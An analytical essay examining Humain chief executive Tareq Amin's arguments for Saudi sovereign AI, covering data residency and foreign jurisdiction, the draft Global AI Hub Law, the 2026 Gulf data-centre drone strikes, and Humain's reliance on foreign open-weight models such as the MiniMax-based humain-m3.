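# Tareq Amin's case for sovereign AI and Saudi data sovereignty

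## What Amin argues and what "sovereign AI" means in the argument

Tareq Amin is the chief executive of Humain, an artificial intelligence company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. In interviews and speeches, Amin argues that the Kingdom should have its own AI infrastructure, models and data rather than depend on foreign technology. This aim is commonly called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can control and keep running without another country's permission. Humain is pursuing it with foreign companies, most of them American. Whether these partnerships are consistent with the aim depends a good deal on what "sovereign" means, and Amin uses the idea in more than one way.

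Amin, a Jordanian-American, spent most of his career in telecoms. According to his biography at the Milken Institute, an American think tank, he was senior director of national planning at the mobile operator T-Mobile and vice-president of carrier solutions at the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. At Reliance Jio, the Indian mobile operator, he was senior vice-president for technology development and automation. In August 2021 he launched Rakuten Symphony, a Japanese business that sells network automation to telecom operators, and in 2022 he also became chief executive of Rakuten Mobile. He then ran Aramco Digital, the technology arm of the state oil company Saudi Aramco, and became head of Humain when it launched.

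The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. Humain calls itself a "full-stack" company because it wants to own all of what it counts as the four layers of an AI business: infrastructure, cloud, data and models, and applications. Part of this existed before 2025. The founders pooled AI assets, including some from Aramco and Aramco Digital, under one national company, according to a Saudi Gazette report on Zawya of Amin's speech at the PIF Private Sector Forum in 2026. In EnterpriseAM's *Humain CEO Tareq Amin on Saudi’s AI transformation* (2025), Amin said that covering every layer is more efficient, because the usual split of computing, cloud and models among separate organisations creates needless complexity.

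In October 2025, Semafor reported that Aramco would become a "significant" minority shareholder in HUMAIN. Aramco and PIF announced the closing of the deal on 1 November 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Aramco now holds 49% through a wholly owned subsidiary, and PIF keeps 51%. Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion (SAR 9.9 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. The press release, reproduced in full in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), gives no value for those assets.

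Amin also wants outside money for Humain. In October 2025 he told Semafor that the company "needs to be listed" within three to four years. By September 2026 he was aiming for 30% of its financing to come from shareholders and 70% from third parties, a mix of debt and equity, according to his interview in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (Martin, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported on that search for investors and quoted a warning that a 2029 listing would come in the middle of construction, with most of the capital spending still ahead. For now the Saudi state firmly controls the company, but that does not determine who controls the chips in its data centres or the models on its servers.

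### Ownership, continuity and choice

"Sovereign AI" can mean any of three things. Under *ownership*, a country owns every component, from the power supply and the chips to the applications. Under *continuity*, it can keep its AI running after a supplier, or the supplier's government, withdraws. Under *choice*, the weakest of the three, it can buy from several suppliers and turn any one of them down.

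A country can easily have one of these without another. Suppose a ministry downloads a foreign open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run on their own machines. The ministry has continuity because nobody abroad can switch off its copy, but it lacks ownership because it did not design the model and may be unable to reproduce it. Now suppose a country buys chips from three American companies. It has a choice of suppliers, but that choice helps little if Washington stops exports from all three. The installed chips would keep working, but no replacements would arrive.

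A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that sovereignty requires ownership, because models go out of date within months while chips, data pipelines and skilled labour endure. Sovereignty over models is therefore, in its words, "symbolic if the foundations remain foreign". Hardly any country meets that standard. The American think tank Brookings (2026) found concentrated choke points at every level, from minerals and energy through computing hardware and networks to data, models and talent. It therefore recommended "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, fixes those it can, spreads its purchases, and insists on technical standards that let it switch suppliers.

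Most AI products sold as "sovereign" offer countries something closer to choice than to full control. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reviewed these products and found that few of the smaller vendors use the word to mean fully domestic. Most build on foreign technology, so in practice the word means "strategic diversification". Products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI do increase a country's control over computing and data, but they often change how the country depends on those companies without ending that dependence. Fortune went further in a 2026 newsletter, suggesting that sovereignty in AI may be "less about control and more about choice". It gave the example of Votee, a developer that trained a model for about $250,000 because it reasoned that governments do not need the most powerful systems.

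Sovereignty ordinarily means control without needing anyone else's permission, and continuity is closest to that. Ownership matters mainly as a way to achieve continuity. A choice of suppliers is useful but is a weak form of sovereignty, and it helps with continuity only if the suppliers would not all leave together.

### The premises of Amin's case

Amin has made his case piecemeal. Put in order, it has five premises:

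1. Relying on technology made elsewhere is a weakness. Amin told EnterpriseAM in 2025 that the idea behind Humain was for the Kingdom to build AI infrastructure itself "rather than relying on technology made elsewhere".
2. Models reflect their training data, so a country whose data is missing from them becomes dependent. Amin gave this argument in an undated interview, Oxford Business Group's *Tareq Amin*.
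3. Cheap energy and available land let the Kingdom host AI at scale. This comes from the same undated interview, and Amin repeated it in his 2026 forum speech: "AI is an energy game."
4. Independence comes from "owning our architecture, our models, and our vision". The words are Amin's, in Fast Company Middle East's *Tareq Amin is building HUMAIN into the Arab world’s most ambitious AI* (2025).
5. Foreign partners speed the work up without costing control. This is in the same 2025 profile, but as the magazine's paraphrase and not in quotation marks.

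From these it would follow that Saudi Arabia can build with foreign firms and still end up with AI of its own.

Amin's 2025 wording of the premise about relying on foreign technology reads like a demand for ownership. He did not explain to EnterpriseAM why such reliance would be harmful. A reason came up a year later, when Martin pointed out that the United States had temporarily cut people off from some AI models and asked what this meant for Humain. Amin replied that with open-weight models he had an answer "regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way". The danger in that exchange is losing access to models, so the premise is most persuasive when it is about keeping them running, which a country can do without making everything at home.

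Amin argues that a model trained without material from the region will not understand the local language, nuance or values, and that this creates dependency. His remedy is to train on good regional datasets from government and private sources, which would make applications for finance, health care, education and law possible. The argument is weak where it moves from a poor model to a dependent country. A model that handles Arabic dialects badly is a bad product, and its users become dependent only if they have no better alternative. A foreign company could also license the same data and improve its model's Arabic, which would not reduce the dependence. The need for regional training data is a reason for Saudi Arabia to control that data and be able to train models on it, but not to own the chips or even to have designed the original model.

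Amin offers the most evidence on energy and land. At the Future Investment Initiative (FII), the Riyadh investment forum, in October 2025, he told CNN that the national grid had spared Humain from building its own substations and saved it 18 months. TahawulTech's *Saudi Arabia has bold ambitions for the AI market* reprinted the interview. In Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*, he said that after he asked the energy ministry to find substations on government land, 16 public bodies identified 211 plots in under six weeks, with more than 14 gigawatts of power available. If these figures, which are Amin's own, are right, land and electricity are the layer that Saudi Arabia owns outright.

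A country can own a site without controlling what runs on it. Amin told Oxford Business Group that hosting was an export opportunity that could make the Kingdom the world's third major centre for AI computing, behind the United States and China. In the 2026 speech he named Amazon, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and xAI among the companies placing or committing AI work there. Such tenants bring in revenue and perhaps some leverage, since a company with expensive machines in Saudi Arabia has a reason to stay on good terms with its hosts. But this case for hosting is about industrial advantage, and it would apply equally to a country that owned no AI.

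### "Innovation sovereignty" and the role of partners

Only the premise about independence plainly calls for ownership, and Amin's idea of "innovation sovereignty" narrows down what the Kingdom has to own. The interviewer from Oxford Business Group introduced the phrase in a question about attracting chip designers and model developers, and Amin defined it: "Innovation sovereignty is created through architecture and intellectual property ownership, not just manufacturing." He wants Saudi Arabia to design next-generation GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, and not merely install them. He proposes agreements to bring foreign chip design teams into the country, paired with programmes to mentor Saudi engineers. He also proposes early investment in young chip companies, with the chip designs developed jointly in the Kingdom.

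There is sense in this, because design rights bring profit and influence over what others build. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has them made by a Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and few people would call Nvidia a minor power in the industry for that reason. But design rights alone do not guarantee a continuous supply. A designer without factories stops shipping when its manufacturer stops production, so the same example counts against using design rights as a test of sovereignty.

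Investing in a design also doesn't amount to owning it. According to the report of the 2026 speech, Humain invested early in chip technology that Nvidia later acquired. That may have been a good investment, but the technology is American-owned. Amin also uses "architecture" loosely. To Oxford Business Group he meant chip designs, but in the line about independence he may have meant the design of models, or of Humain's whole system. The claim to independence is much easier to meet for the whole system than for chip designs.

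Humain's partnerships put the most strain on Amin's case. Amin has said that "strategic partnerships are essential", though he was talking about chip design teams. In a statement for LEAP, the Saudi technology conference, in August 2026, he called infrastructure "only the starting point" and credited the American companies Adobe and Qualcomm with helping Humain to turn "compute into capability", as TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reported. Neither remark is about control, but Amin did address it in the interview with Martin, when he said of Reflection AI, an American model developer, that "they provide us the sovereignty that we need".

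That sentence makes no sense if sovereignty means ownership, since a foreign company cannot own Saudi Arabia's technology on its behalf. It can make sense if sovereignty means continuity, which depends on what Saudi Arabia keeps when the partner leaves. It would keep a copy of a model and whatever its engineers have learned by working on it, but not an online service or a promise of next year's chips. The claim that partners don't reduce Saudi control therefore needs to be checked for each contract.

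Amin's partners and colleagues use the word "sovereign" as freely as he does. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, announced in August 2026 a collaboration with Humain "to support sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia". The word can hardly mean ownership there, since a French company supplies the models. At LEAP a week later, Karin Araman, who runs a Humain unit called Node, led a session titled *Running Sovereignty*. According to the programme, it would show what sovereignty looks like "when it's running", from GPUs to an Arabic model and the applications on top. That describes a working system inside the country, whoever designed its parts. Both are company statements that don't commit Amin to anything.

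### From owning to keeping options open

Amin's emphasis shifted over about a year. In 2025 he spoke of building and owning. His 2026 forum speech, as the Saudi Gazette paraphrased it, included both choice, since Humain was spreading its chip purchases across AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and ownership, since its researchers built proprietary models to avoid relying exclusively on open-source derivatives. At LEAP on 31 August 2026 he summed up Humain's work as "building that intelligence in Saudi Arabia", in the words of Arab News' *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships* (2026). That phrase describes where the work happens but leaves open whose technology it is.

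Amin gave the fullest recent statement of his position a week later, in the interview with Martin. He made no later one at the FII, whose organisers moved the 2026 forum to October 2027 because of regional tensions, according to Xinhua's *FII Institute reschedules 10th Future Investment Initiative to Oct. 2027* (2026). In the interview, Amin conceded that nobody in the Middle East could yet claim to have built a state-of-the-art model, though he expected the region to catch up eventually. He wanted Humain to be a marketplace, "a Switzerland for open models", and called open-weight models his short-term "strategy to guarantee sovereignty".

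A charitable reading is that open models from several sources provide choice and continuity now, and Saudi models will provide ownership later, once there are enough researchers and computing power. This sequence is coherent and more realistic than the language of 2025. It also means that the line about owning "our models" described a goal more than the situation at the time.

Amin accepted early that Humain's choice of suppliers would be limited. In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for American approval to buy advanced chips, he said he had given US officials detailed guarantees, including that the company would buy no equipment from Huawei, his former employer. "I will never do that," he said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech in Bid for US* (2025). A year later Humain had a platform that ran on M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Humain can stay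 neutral on open models because anyone may download them, but it had to take a side on chips before it could buy any.

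## Data sovereignty: where Saudi data is kept and whose law governs it

Amin's most definite claims about sovereignty are about data. In 2025 he told EnterpriseAM that Humain Chat, the company's Arabic chatbot, runs on Saudi servers, "ensuring data sovereignty and security", and that Humain handles users' information under the Kingdom's rules. Fast Company Middle East also paraphrases him as saying that a rebuilt internet would stay global but let each nation protect its infrastructure and data.

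The claim about Humain Chat treats two things as one. Data residency means that data sits inside a country's borders. Data sovereignty means that the state has effective legal and practical authority over it. Saudi servers provide residency, but sovereignty depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Where does the data sit?
2. Whose courts can demand it?
3. Who operates the machines?
4. Who holds the encryption keys?

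In 2025, Humain Chat's data may have been kept entirely in Saudi Arabia and governed only by Saudi law. According to Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia's Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier* (2025), Humain emphasised that its infrastructure was entirely in the Kingdom, under national jurisdiction. That no longer describes all of its products. In a May 2026 press release, HUMAIN (2026) announced that Humain One, its system for running a business with AI agents, would be available through Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS then had 39 cloud regions around the world, each a cluster of data centres that it runs as a unit.

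### A hospital's records on Amazon's machines

Suppose a Saudi hospital uses Humain One to book appointments and summarise patients' records, and runs it in the AWS region in Saudi Arabia. Amazon said in August 2026 that this region was on track to open in December. Humain's release describes Humain One as suitable for regulated industries, so the two companies are aiming at customers like this hospital.

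The records would be stored in Saudi Arabia. AWS customers choose the region for their data. Under the AWS Customer Agreement, which ConductAtlas quotes, the company will not move content out of that region or disclose it except to comply with the law or a binding government order.

Both Saudi and American courts could demand the records. In March 2018 the US Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession, Custody, or Control* that the test is whether the provider has "possession, custody, or control" of the data. The statute applies whether the information is "within or outside of the United States" (quoted in Uptime Institute, 2025). A US court could therefore order Amazon to produce records from a server in Saudi Arabia, although Amazon might dispute that it controlled them.

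American investigators would still need a legal order, such as a warrant. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* says that no government gets automatic access. It also reports that the Act has led to no disclosures to the US government of enterprise or government customers' content stored outside the United States since 2020, when AWS began publishing the figure. On its security blog, AWS promises to resist requests that conflict with local law and to notify customers before disclosing content. The record suggests that the risk to an ordinary hospital is small, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a serious dispute between Washington and Riyadh, when sovereignty would matter most.

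AWS would run the hardware and the cloud service, and Humain would supply the software on top. Humain's release describes the region as "sovereign-by-design", but Amazon applies that phrase to every AWS region, so it gives the Saudi one no special legal status. On its digital sovereignty page, AWS uses the phrase for controls that let customers choose where their data goes, restrict who can see it, encrypt it, and spread their systems over at least three isolated sites in a region. These controls are useful, but an American company would still run the machines.

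AWS has gone further in Europe. In January 2026 it opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, according to PPC Land's *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI zone by 2028*. Amazon's *Built, operated, controlled, and secured in Europe* describes the cloud's separate governance structure, which has its own managing director. The parent company is still American, so even this arrangement does not settle which country's courts can demand data. Amazon's announcement of the Saudi region mentions no separate governance structure.

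### How far encryption keys help

Encryption is the hospital's best protection against a foreign order. Large cloud providers encrypt stored data by default, according to Uptime Institute, but a provider that holds the keys can decrypt it. The hospital could manage its own keys in AWS's key service, and AWS says its operators cannot access them there. It could also keep the keys outside AWS, using a feature called External Key Store. If ordered to produce the stored files, Amazon could then hand over only encrypted data.

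However, Humain One cannot summarise scrambled text, so a readable copy of a record has to be in the memory of an AWS machine while the software works on it. The Nitro System, the specialised hardware and software on which AWS computing runs, protects that copy. AWS designed the system so that nobody, including its own staff, can access a customer's work without permission, and the security company NCC Group has reviewed the design. This makes secret access much harder, but AWS builds and maintains the system, so the hospital still relies on AWS to limit AWS's access.

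It also matters who holds the encryption keys. Humain sells Humain One through AWS Marketplace, and customers can install it in their existing AWS environments. A hospital that did this could hold the keys itself. If Humain ran the software for the hospital, Humain might hold them instead, and it could later come under the jurisdiction of American courts. US jurisdiction can extend to foreign companies that do enough business in the country. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* that Amin plans to list Humain on the stock market in New York as well as Saudi Arabia.

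If the hospital held its own encryption keys, nobody could read its records without permission, even if AWS withdrew from the Kingdom. But after a withdrawal, the hospital couldn't read them either unless it had a copy elsewhere. The keys would therefore leave the hospital with data residency and strong confidentiality, which are worth having but are less than the "data sovereignty" in Humain's description of the product.

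### What Saudi law requires

The hospital's main duties to its patients come from the Personal Data Protection Law. Saudi Arabia issued the law in 2021, amended it in 2023 and has fully enforced it since September 2024. An organisation must tell people why it is collecting their data, collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure, and let people see and correct it. It needs their consent unless an exception applies. Health data counts as sensitive, and the law limits access to it more tightly.

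The law allows an organisation to send data abroad for certain purposes, including to meet an obligation to which the person concerned is a party. The transfer must not harm national security or the Kingdom's vital interests, the data must have adequate protection at its destination, and the organisation must send only what is necessary. These conditions do not apply in cases of extreme necessity, such as saving a patient's life, or when the purpose is to prevent or treat disease.

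A state hospital would have to follow more rules. The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists data classification policies for public bodies, controls from the National Cybersecurity Authority, and the telecoms regulator's oversight of cloud computing. A guideline on generative AI for government bodies also prohibits using restricted data. The details are still changing. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, a consultancy report from July 2026, counts three draft consultations related to the privacy law among the measures regulators had issued since March.

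Public bodies also have exemptions that let them process personal data without consent for security purposes or to satisfy judicial requirements. An organisation may disclose data to a public body that requests it for security or in the public interest. So even if data sovereignty keeps a Saudi patient's records safe from an American court, the patient may still have little say over what Saudi officials do with them.

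The state that controls Humain also polices its use of data. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) enforces the privacy law. It also leads the national AI strategy, as CMS notes, and helped develop ALLaM, the Arabic model behind Humain Chat. A patient who complained about Humain would be asking one part of the state to act against another.

Stephen Beard, who arranges property deals at Knight Frank in Dubai, raised a related doubt in Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*, asking "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" He was talking about investors, who, unlike patients, can ask for a higher return to cover the risk. Computer Weekly has also reported an order for Saudi Arabia to pay £3 million to a UK dissident targeted with Pegasus spyware. That case wasn't about cloud records, but it helps explain why a critic of the government might prefer a server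 outside the Kingdom.

Humain's closest reply to this objection came from its deputy chief executive, Yaser Al-Onaizan, who told Arab News that privacy was a "fundamental" requirement and that the company's approach rested on "full compliance" with the Personal Data Protection Law. This does not answer the objection, which is partly about the exemptions in that law. Humain could make a better reply by pointing out that every state has security exemptions and that the CLOUD Act itself serves American investigators. The important question is then whether independent courts and regulators can check how officials use such exemptions. Keeping the data in Saudi Arabia makes that question more important, because a Saudi order could also reach the hospital's keys.

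### Data embassies and the Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia also wants to host other countries' data, and has proposed letting foreign law apply on Saudi soil to attract it. A data embassy is a data centre in one country whose contents are under the law of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, said at Davos in January 2025 that the Kingdom was working on rules for data embassies. On 14 April the telecoms regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation until 14 May.

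The draft is about hosting data and does not regulate AI, despite its name. It provides for three kinds of "hub", each a data centre or a separate part of one. The table draws on Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government, for its own use | A private operator | A Saudi-incorporated provider with official approval |
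| Whose law applies | That government's | The partner country's | That of the customer's home country |
| What it needs | An agreement between the two states | An agreement between the two states, and one with the operator | Saudi approval of the provider and the chosen country |

Private hubs would have privileges much like those of an embassy. Saudi officials could enter only in an emergency such as a fire, according to O'Connell (2025) in *KSA*. For a virtual hub, courts in the customer's home country could order the provider to produce or preserve the customer's data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the order.

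This arrangement can be consistent with Saudi data sovereignty. It covers foreign data, and Saudi Arabia would be giving other countries the authority over their own data that Amin wants every nation to have. A state that accepts an embassy remains sovereign because it has agreed to the embassy's privileges and can withdraw them. The Saudi hospital's records could not come under foreign law in a virtual hub, because only the customer's home country qualifies.

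Saudi Arabia's power to withdraw is a problem for the guest country. The Saudi Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations ceased, and the guest would normally have 120 days to move its data out. In a virtual hub, Saudi authorities could also act against hosting that they reasonably considered harmful to the Kingdom or another state. The guest would therefore have legal authority over its data only for as long as Saudi Arabia allowed it. Ghosh, Wade and Brown similarly say in *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* that data embassies depend on the host's commitment to respect the legal boundary. EnterpriseAM noted that it was uncertain whether the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, would apply to data centres.

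American providers complicate the scheme further. If a German company used a virtual hub run by an Amazon subsidiary, the draft would give German courts exclusive jurisdiction over the company's data. But a Saudi statute cannot cancel an American court's authority over Amazon, so the CLOUD Act could still apply. EnterpriseAM also relayed a suggestion from Bloomberg that data embassies, which are meant to attract foreign customers, might let the United States control computing power in the Kingdom and keep it from China.

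The draft does not appear to have become law, so data embassies are not yet an advantage the Kingdom can offer. CMS's undated guide to Saudi AI regulation describes the draft as "not yet in force", and no report of its enactment had appeared by early December 2026. According to Reed Smith, it would take effect sixty days after publication in the official gazette.

### Backups and the drone strikes of March 2026

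Keeping data at home also has a physical risk. In early March 2026, while Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage.

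Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate sites set up so that if a fire or a power cut disables one, the others can take over. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region at the same time, so the usual recovery plans failed. Several large banks in the Emirates reported outages. AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and to move their work to regions outside the Middle East.

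Some customers could not legally do that. Christian names government agencies, financial institutions and healthcare providers among those under strict residency rules, and they had to wait while the local sites were offline. BTW Media's *AWS Bahrain Cloud Disrupted After Drone Activity* records a second disruption in Bahrain later in March. Five months later, when AWS confirmed that its Saudi region would open in December, two of its Gulf regions were still offline, according to The Stack's *While its other Persian Gulf data centers remain idle*. The Saudi region will have three zones, as the UAE region did.

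The hospital would face the same choice. Saudi privacy law's exception for saving lives might let it send records abroad in an emergency, but the originals could already be destroyed by then, so it needs to make the copy beforehand. A second site in the Kingdom, far from the first and with a different provider, would satisfy a residency rule and survive a local attack, though perhaps not a wider war. An encrypted copy in Europe would be safer from drones, and the foreign host could not read it if the keys stayed in Saudi Arabia, but a strict residency rule might still forbid this. Christian expects that governments may eventually have to amend such rules to allow foreign backups.

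A data embassy abroad could also help Saudi Arabia. Computer Weekly notes that Estonia and Monaco set up data embassies in Luxembourg to hold government backups because they had nowhere safe to put them at home. A Saudi data embassy in Europe could keep copies of hospital records under Saudi law and out of range of a Gulf war. The Kingdom would then depend on its host's continued permission, just as foreign governments with data embassies in Riyadh would.

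## Model sovereignty: from training ALLaM to adapting open-weight models

In 2025 Amin presented a Saudi model as proof that the region could make advanced AI itself. A year later he was relying mainly on models that foreign companies had built and published, and he called this a way to guarantee sovereignty.

### ALLaM and the claim of 2025

The Saudi model was ALLaM 34B, the version that powers Humain Chat. It has 34 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Amin told Fast Company Middle East that it showed "advanced models can be built here". Humain's web page *POWERING THE NEXT GENERATION OF AI* describes it as "Built in Saudi Arabia by Saudis". Humain says that the training data included more than 500 billion Arabic tokens (words or parts of words) and that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model.

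It is less clear how much of ALLaM began in Saudi Arabia. Arab News reported in 2025 that Humain had built the model in Arabic "from the ground up" instead of adapting foreign technology. But *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post in the newsletter Consensus Drift, lists ALLaM among the models built on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. The post's writer also co-wrote an index of government-backed AI projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The post does not distinguish between versions of ALLaM, so the 34B model may have had a separate origin. Still, the Saudi programme seems to have used an American base for at least part of its work.

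SDAIA has published a smaller model, *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview*, for anyone to download. Humain offered the 34B version only as a closed web service, so Nacar (2025) had to test it through the chat window for *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*. Closed access does not reduce Saudi control, since Humain runs the model itself. But an Egyptian company that used ALLaM 34B would depend on Humain much as Saudi companies depend on American developers.

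By September 2026 Amin was more modest about ALLaM. He told Martin that training it had gone "relatively well" and had taught his team how such models work, but it had used about 4,000 GPUs, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. He said the obstacles to building a frontier model, meaning one that matches the best in the world, were too few researchers with the know-how and too little computing power. He conceded that nobody in the Middle East had yet built one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* reports that Counterpoint Research ranked the Middle East first among the world's regions for the maturity of its sovereign AI, largely because of Falcon H1, a model from the United Arab Emirates. That ranking is compatible with Amin's view, because a region can lead in home-built models while all of them are well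 behind the frontier.

A South Korean project suggests that computing power is not the only obstacle. CNAS's index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, records that a consortium led by SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter model from scratch in about 73 days, on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. Amin did not say which GPUs ALLaM used, so the comparison is rough, but 4,000 GPUs would probably be enough for Humain to train a large model. Reaching the frontier is much harder. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that every national model trained from scratch lagged far behind it.

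### The American withdrawal of June 2026

Amin made these remarks when asked about the United States cutting people off from AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on 1 July, as Lawfare reported that October. One of them, Fable 5, had been on sale for only a few days, according to *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the main reaction abroad was concern that Washington held a "kill switch" over AI models, which strengthened the case for sovereignty.

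The order was effective because customers used the models through an API, which sends their text to the developer's servers and returns a reply. The developer never hands over the model, so customers who lose the connection can no longer use it. A foreign government can stop the developer of an open-weight model from publishing the next version, but it cannot take back the files that Humain has already copied.

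### "A Switzerland for open models"

Humain Node is Humain's marketplace for open models, where developers and businesses can use models from Humain and other companies. The comparison with Switzerland refers to neutrality between the United States and China.

This neutrality gives Humain some protection. An American order to Reflection AI would not directly bind Mistral, which is French, or MiniMax, which is Chinese, so Humain is unlikely to lose all three at once. Humain's customers get less protection. A Saudi bank that uses a model through Node still sends text to another company's servers, although that company is Saudi.

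Humain's agreements with its suppliers are looser than the word "partnership" suggests. It has agreed to host the American company Reflection AI's open-weight models on infrastructure in the Kingdom. The companies are still exploring deals for computing capacity and for customising the models, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). Amin told Martin that the relationship would also keep teaching his engineers how to improve ALLaM until it became a frontier model. This training would be the most lasting benefit, because the engineers would keep their skills if Reflection left, but it probably depends on the customisation work that the companies have yet to agree on.

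Mistral values its collaboration with Humain at hundreds of millions of euros but does not specify who will pay whom. The companies will work on developing and localising models, beginning with cybersecurity and voice. They "plan to" develop frontier models that are strong in Arabic and sell AI together to regulated industries, and Mistral "will explore" using Humain's data centres. According to the announcement, results may differ because of "subsequent commercial agreements", so the companies apparently still have important terms to negotiate.

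Under its agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer, Humain will set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for Cohere's next generation of models, Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* reports. Amin told Martin that the industry spends an average of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt on building data centres. At that rate, 50 megawatts would cost $550 million to $600 million. The companies also intend to work together on sovereign AI models, but supplying Cohere with computing capacity does not by itself give Saudi Arabia a model.

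### humain-m3, an Arabic model from a Chinese base

Humain has gone furthest with MiniMax. At LEAP on 3 September 2026, it announced humain-m3, an Arabic model. The announcement carried by GDN Online described the model as commissioned by Humain and delivered by MiniMax. The headline of the original press release names MiniMax as the developer (HUMAIN, 2026).

MiniMax had published the base model, MiniMax-M3, three months earlier. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, it has about 428 billion parameters. Its "mixture of experts" design divides much of the model into separate blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. About 23 billion parameters are active at a time, which makes the model cheaper to run than its size suggests. To produce humain-m3, the developers trained MiniMax-M3 further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text, roughly twice the amount that Humain reported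 for ALLaM 34B.

Humain then compared the resulting model with other models on seven public Arabic tests. Wallstreetcn reports the averages, and the base model's score follows from a reported gain of 9.03 percentage points.

| Model | Developer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| humain-m3 | MiniMax, for Humain | 89.37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 87.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 87.30% |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 80.34% |

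The nine-point gain is good evidence that further training can make a foreign model markedly better in a country's own language. The two-point lead over the American models is less convincing, because Humain published the scores itself and small margins can depend on how the testers set up the questions. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a public leaderboard, later corrected some of its scores slightly because a bug had left out passages that some questions referred to. The American models' scores of 87% also count somewhat against Amin's view that models trained elsewhere will not understand the region, though such tests may miss dialect and local values.

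Humain expected to release the weights in October 2026, once safety training was complete. LLM Reference's catalogue entry, *HUMAIN M3*, listed them as "Not released" in September, and no report of a release had appeared by early December. Amin has announced a December rollout of Humain's AI stack (Alhamawi, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, 2026), which may include the weights. Humain presumably has its own copy, since it offers the model on Node, so the delay matters mostly to Saudi ministries and companies that want to run humain-m3 without relying on Humain.

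Many of those companies would also need permission from MiniMax, a Chinese company. Humain plans to release the weights under the MiniMax Community License. SemiAnalysis explains that this licence allows non-commercial use but requires commercial users to display "Built with MiniMax M3". A company with annual revenue above $20 million must also get written authorisation from MiniMax before using the model commercially. Any large Saudi bank would be over that limit, so MiniMax could refuse to let it use the model for business, though it could not switch off the bank's copy. Humain may have negotiated better terms for itself because it commissioned the model.

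According to the CNAS index, most other countries understand sovereignty over models as the ability to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign company's API or licence terms. Downloading humain-m3 would remove the dependence on an API, but a large company would still depend on the licence.

### What a downloaded model provides

If every foreign AI company stopped dealing with Saudi Arabia, a Saudi ministry with humain-m3 on its own servers could still run the model unchanged. Its engineers could also continue to train it, for instance on new Saudi regulations. Amin is right about this, and it is the strongest part of his case for open weights. CNAS (2026) similarly found that governments increasingly see open-weight models as the most practical way to avoid being tied to one vendor.

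The ministry's difficulties would come later, as its model went out of date. Open models are now close to the best closed ones. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, puts the gap at two to five months, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. This supports Amin's remark to Martin that open models are "reaching frontier levels". But the gap stays small only because developers keep publishing new models, and a country that could no longer get them would fall further behind.

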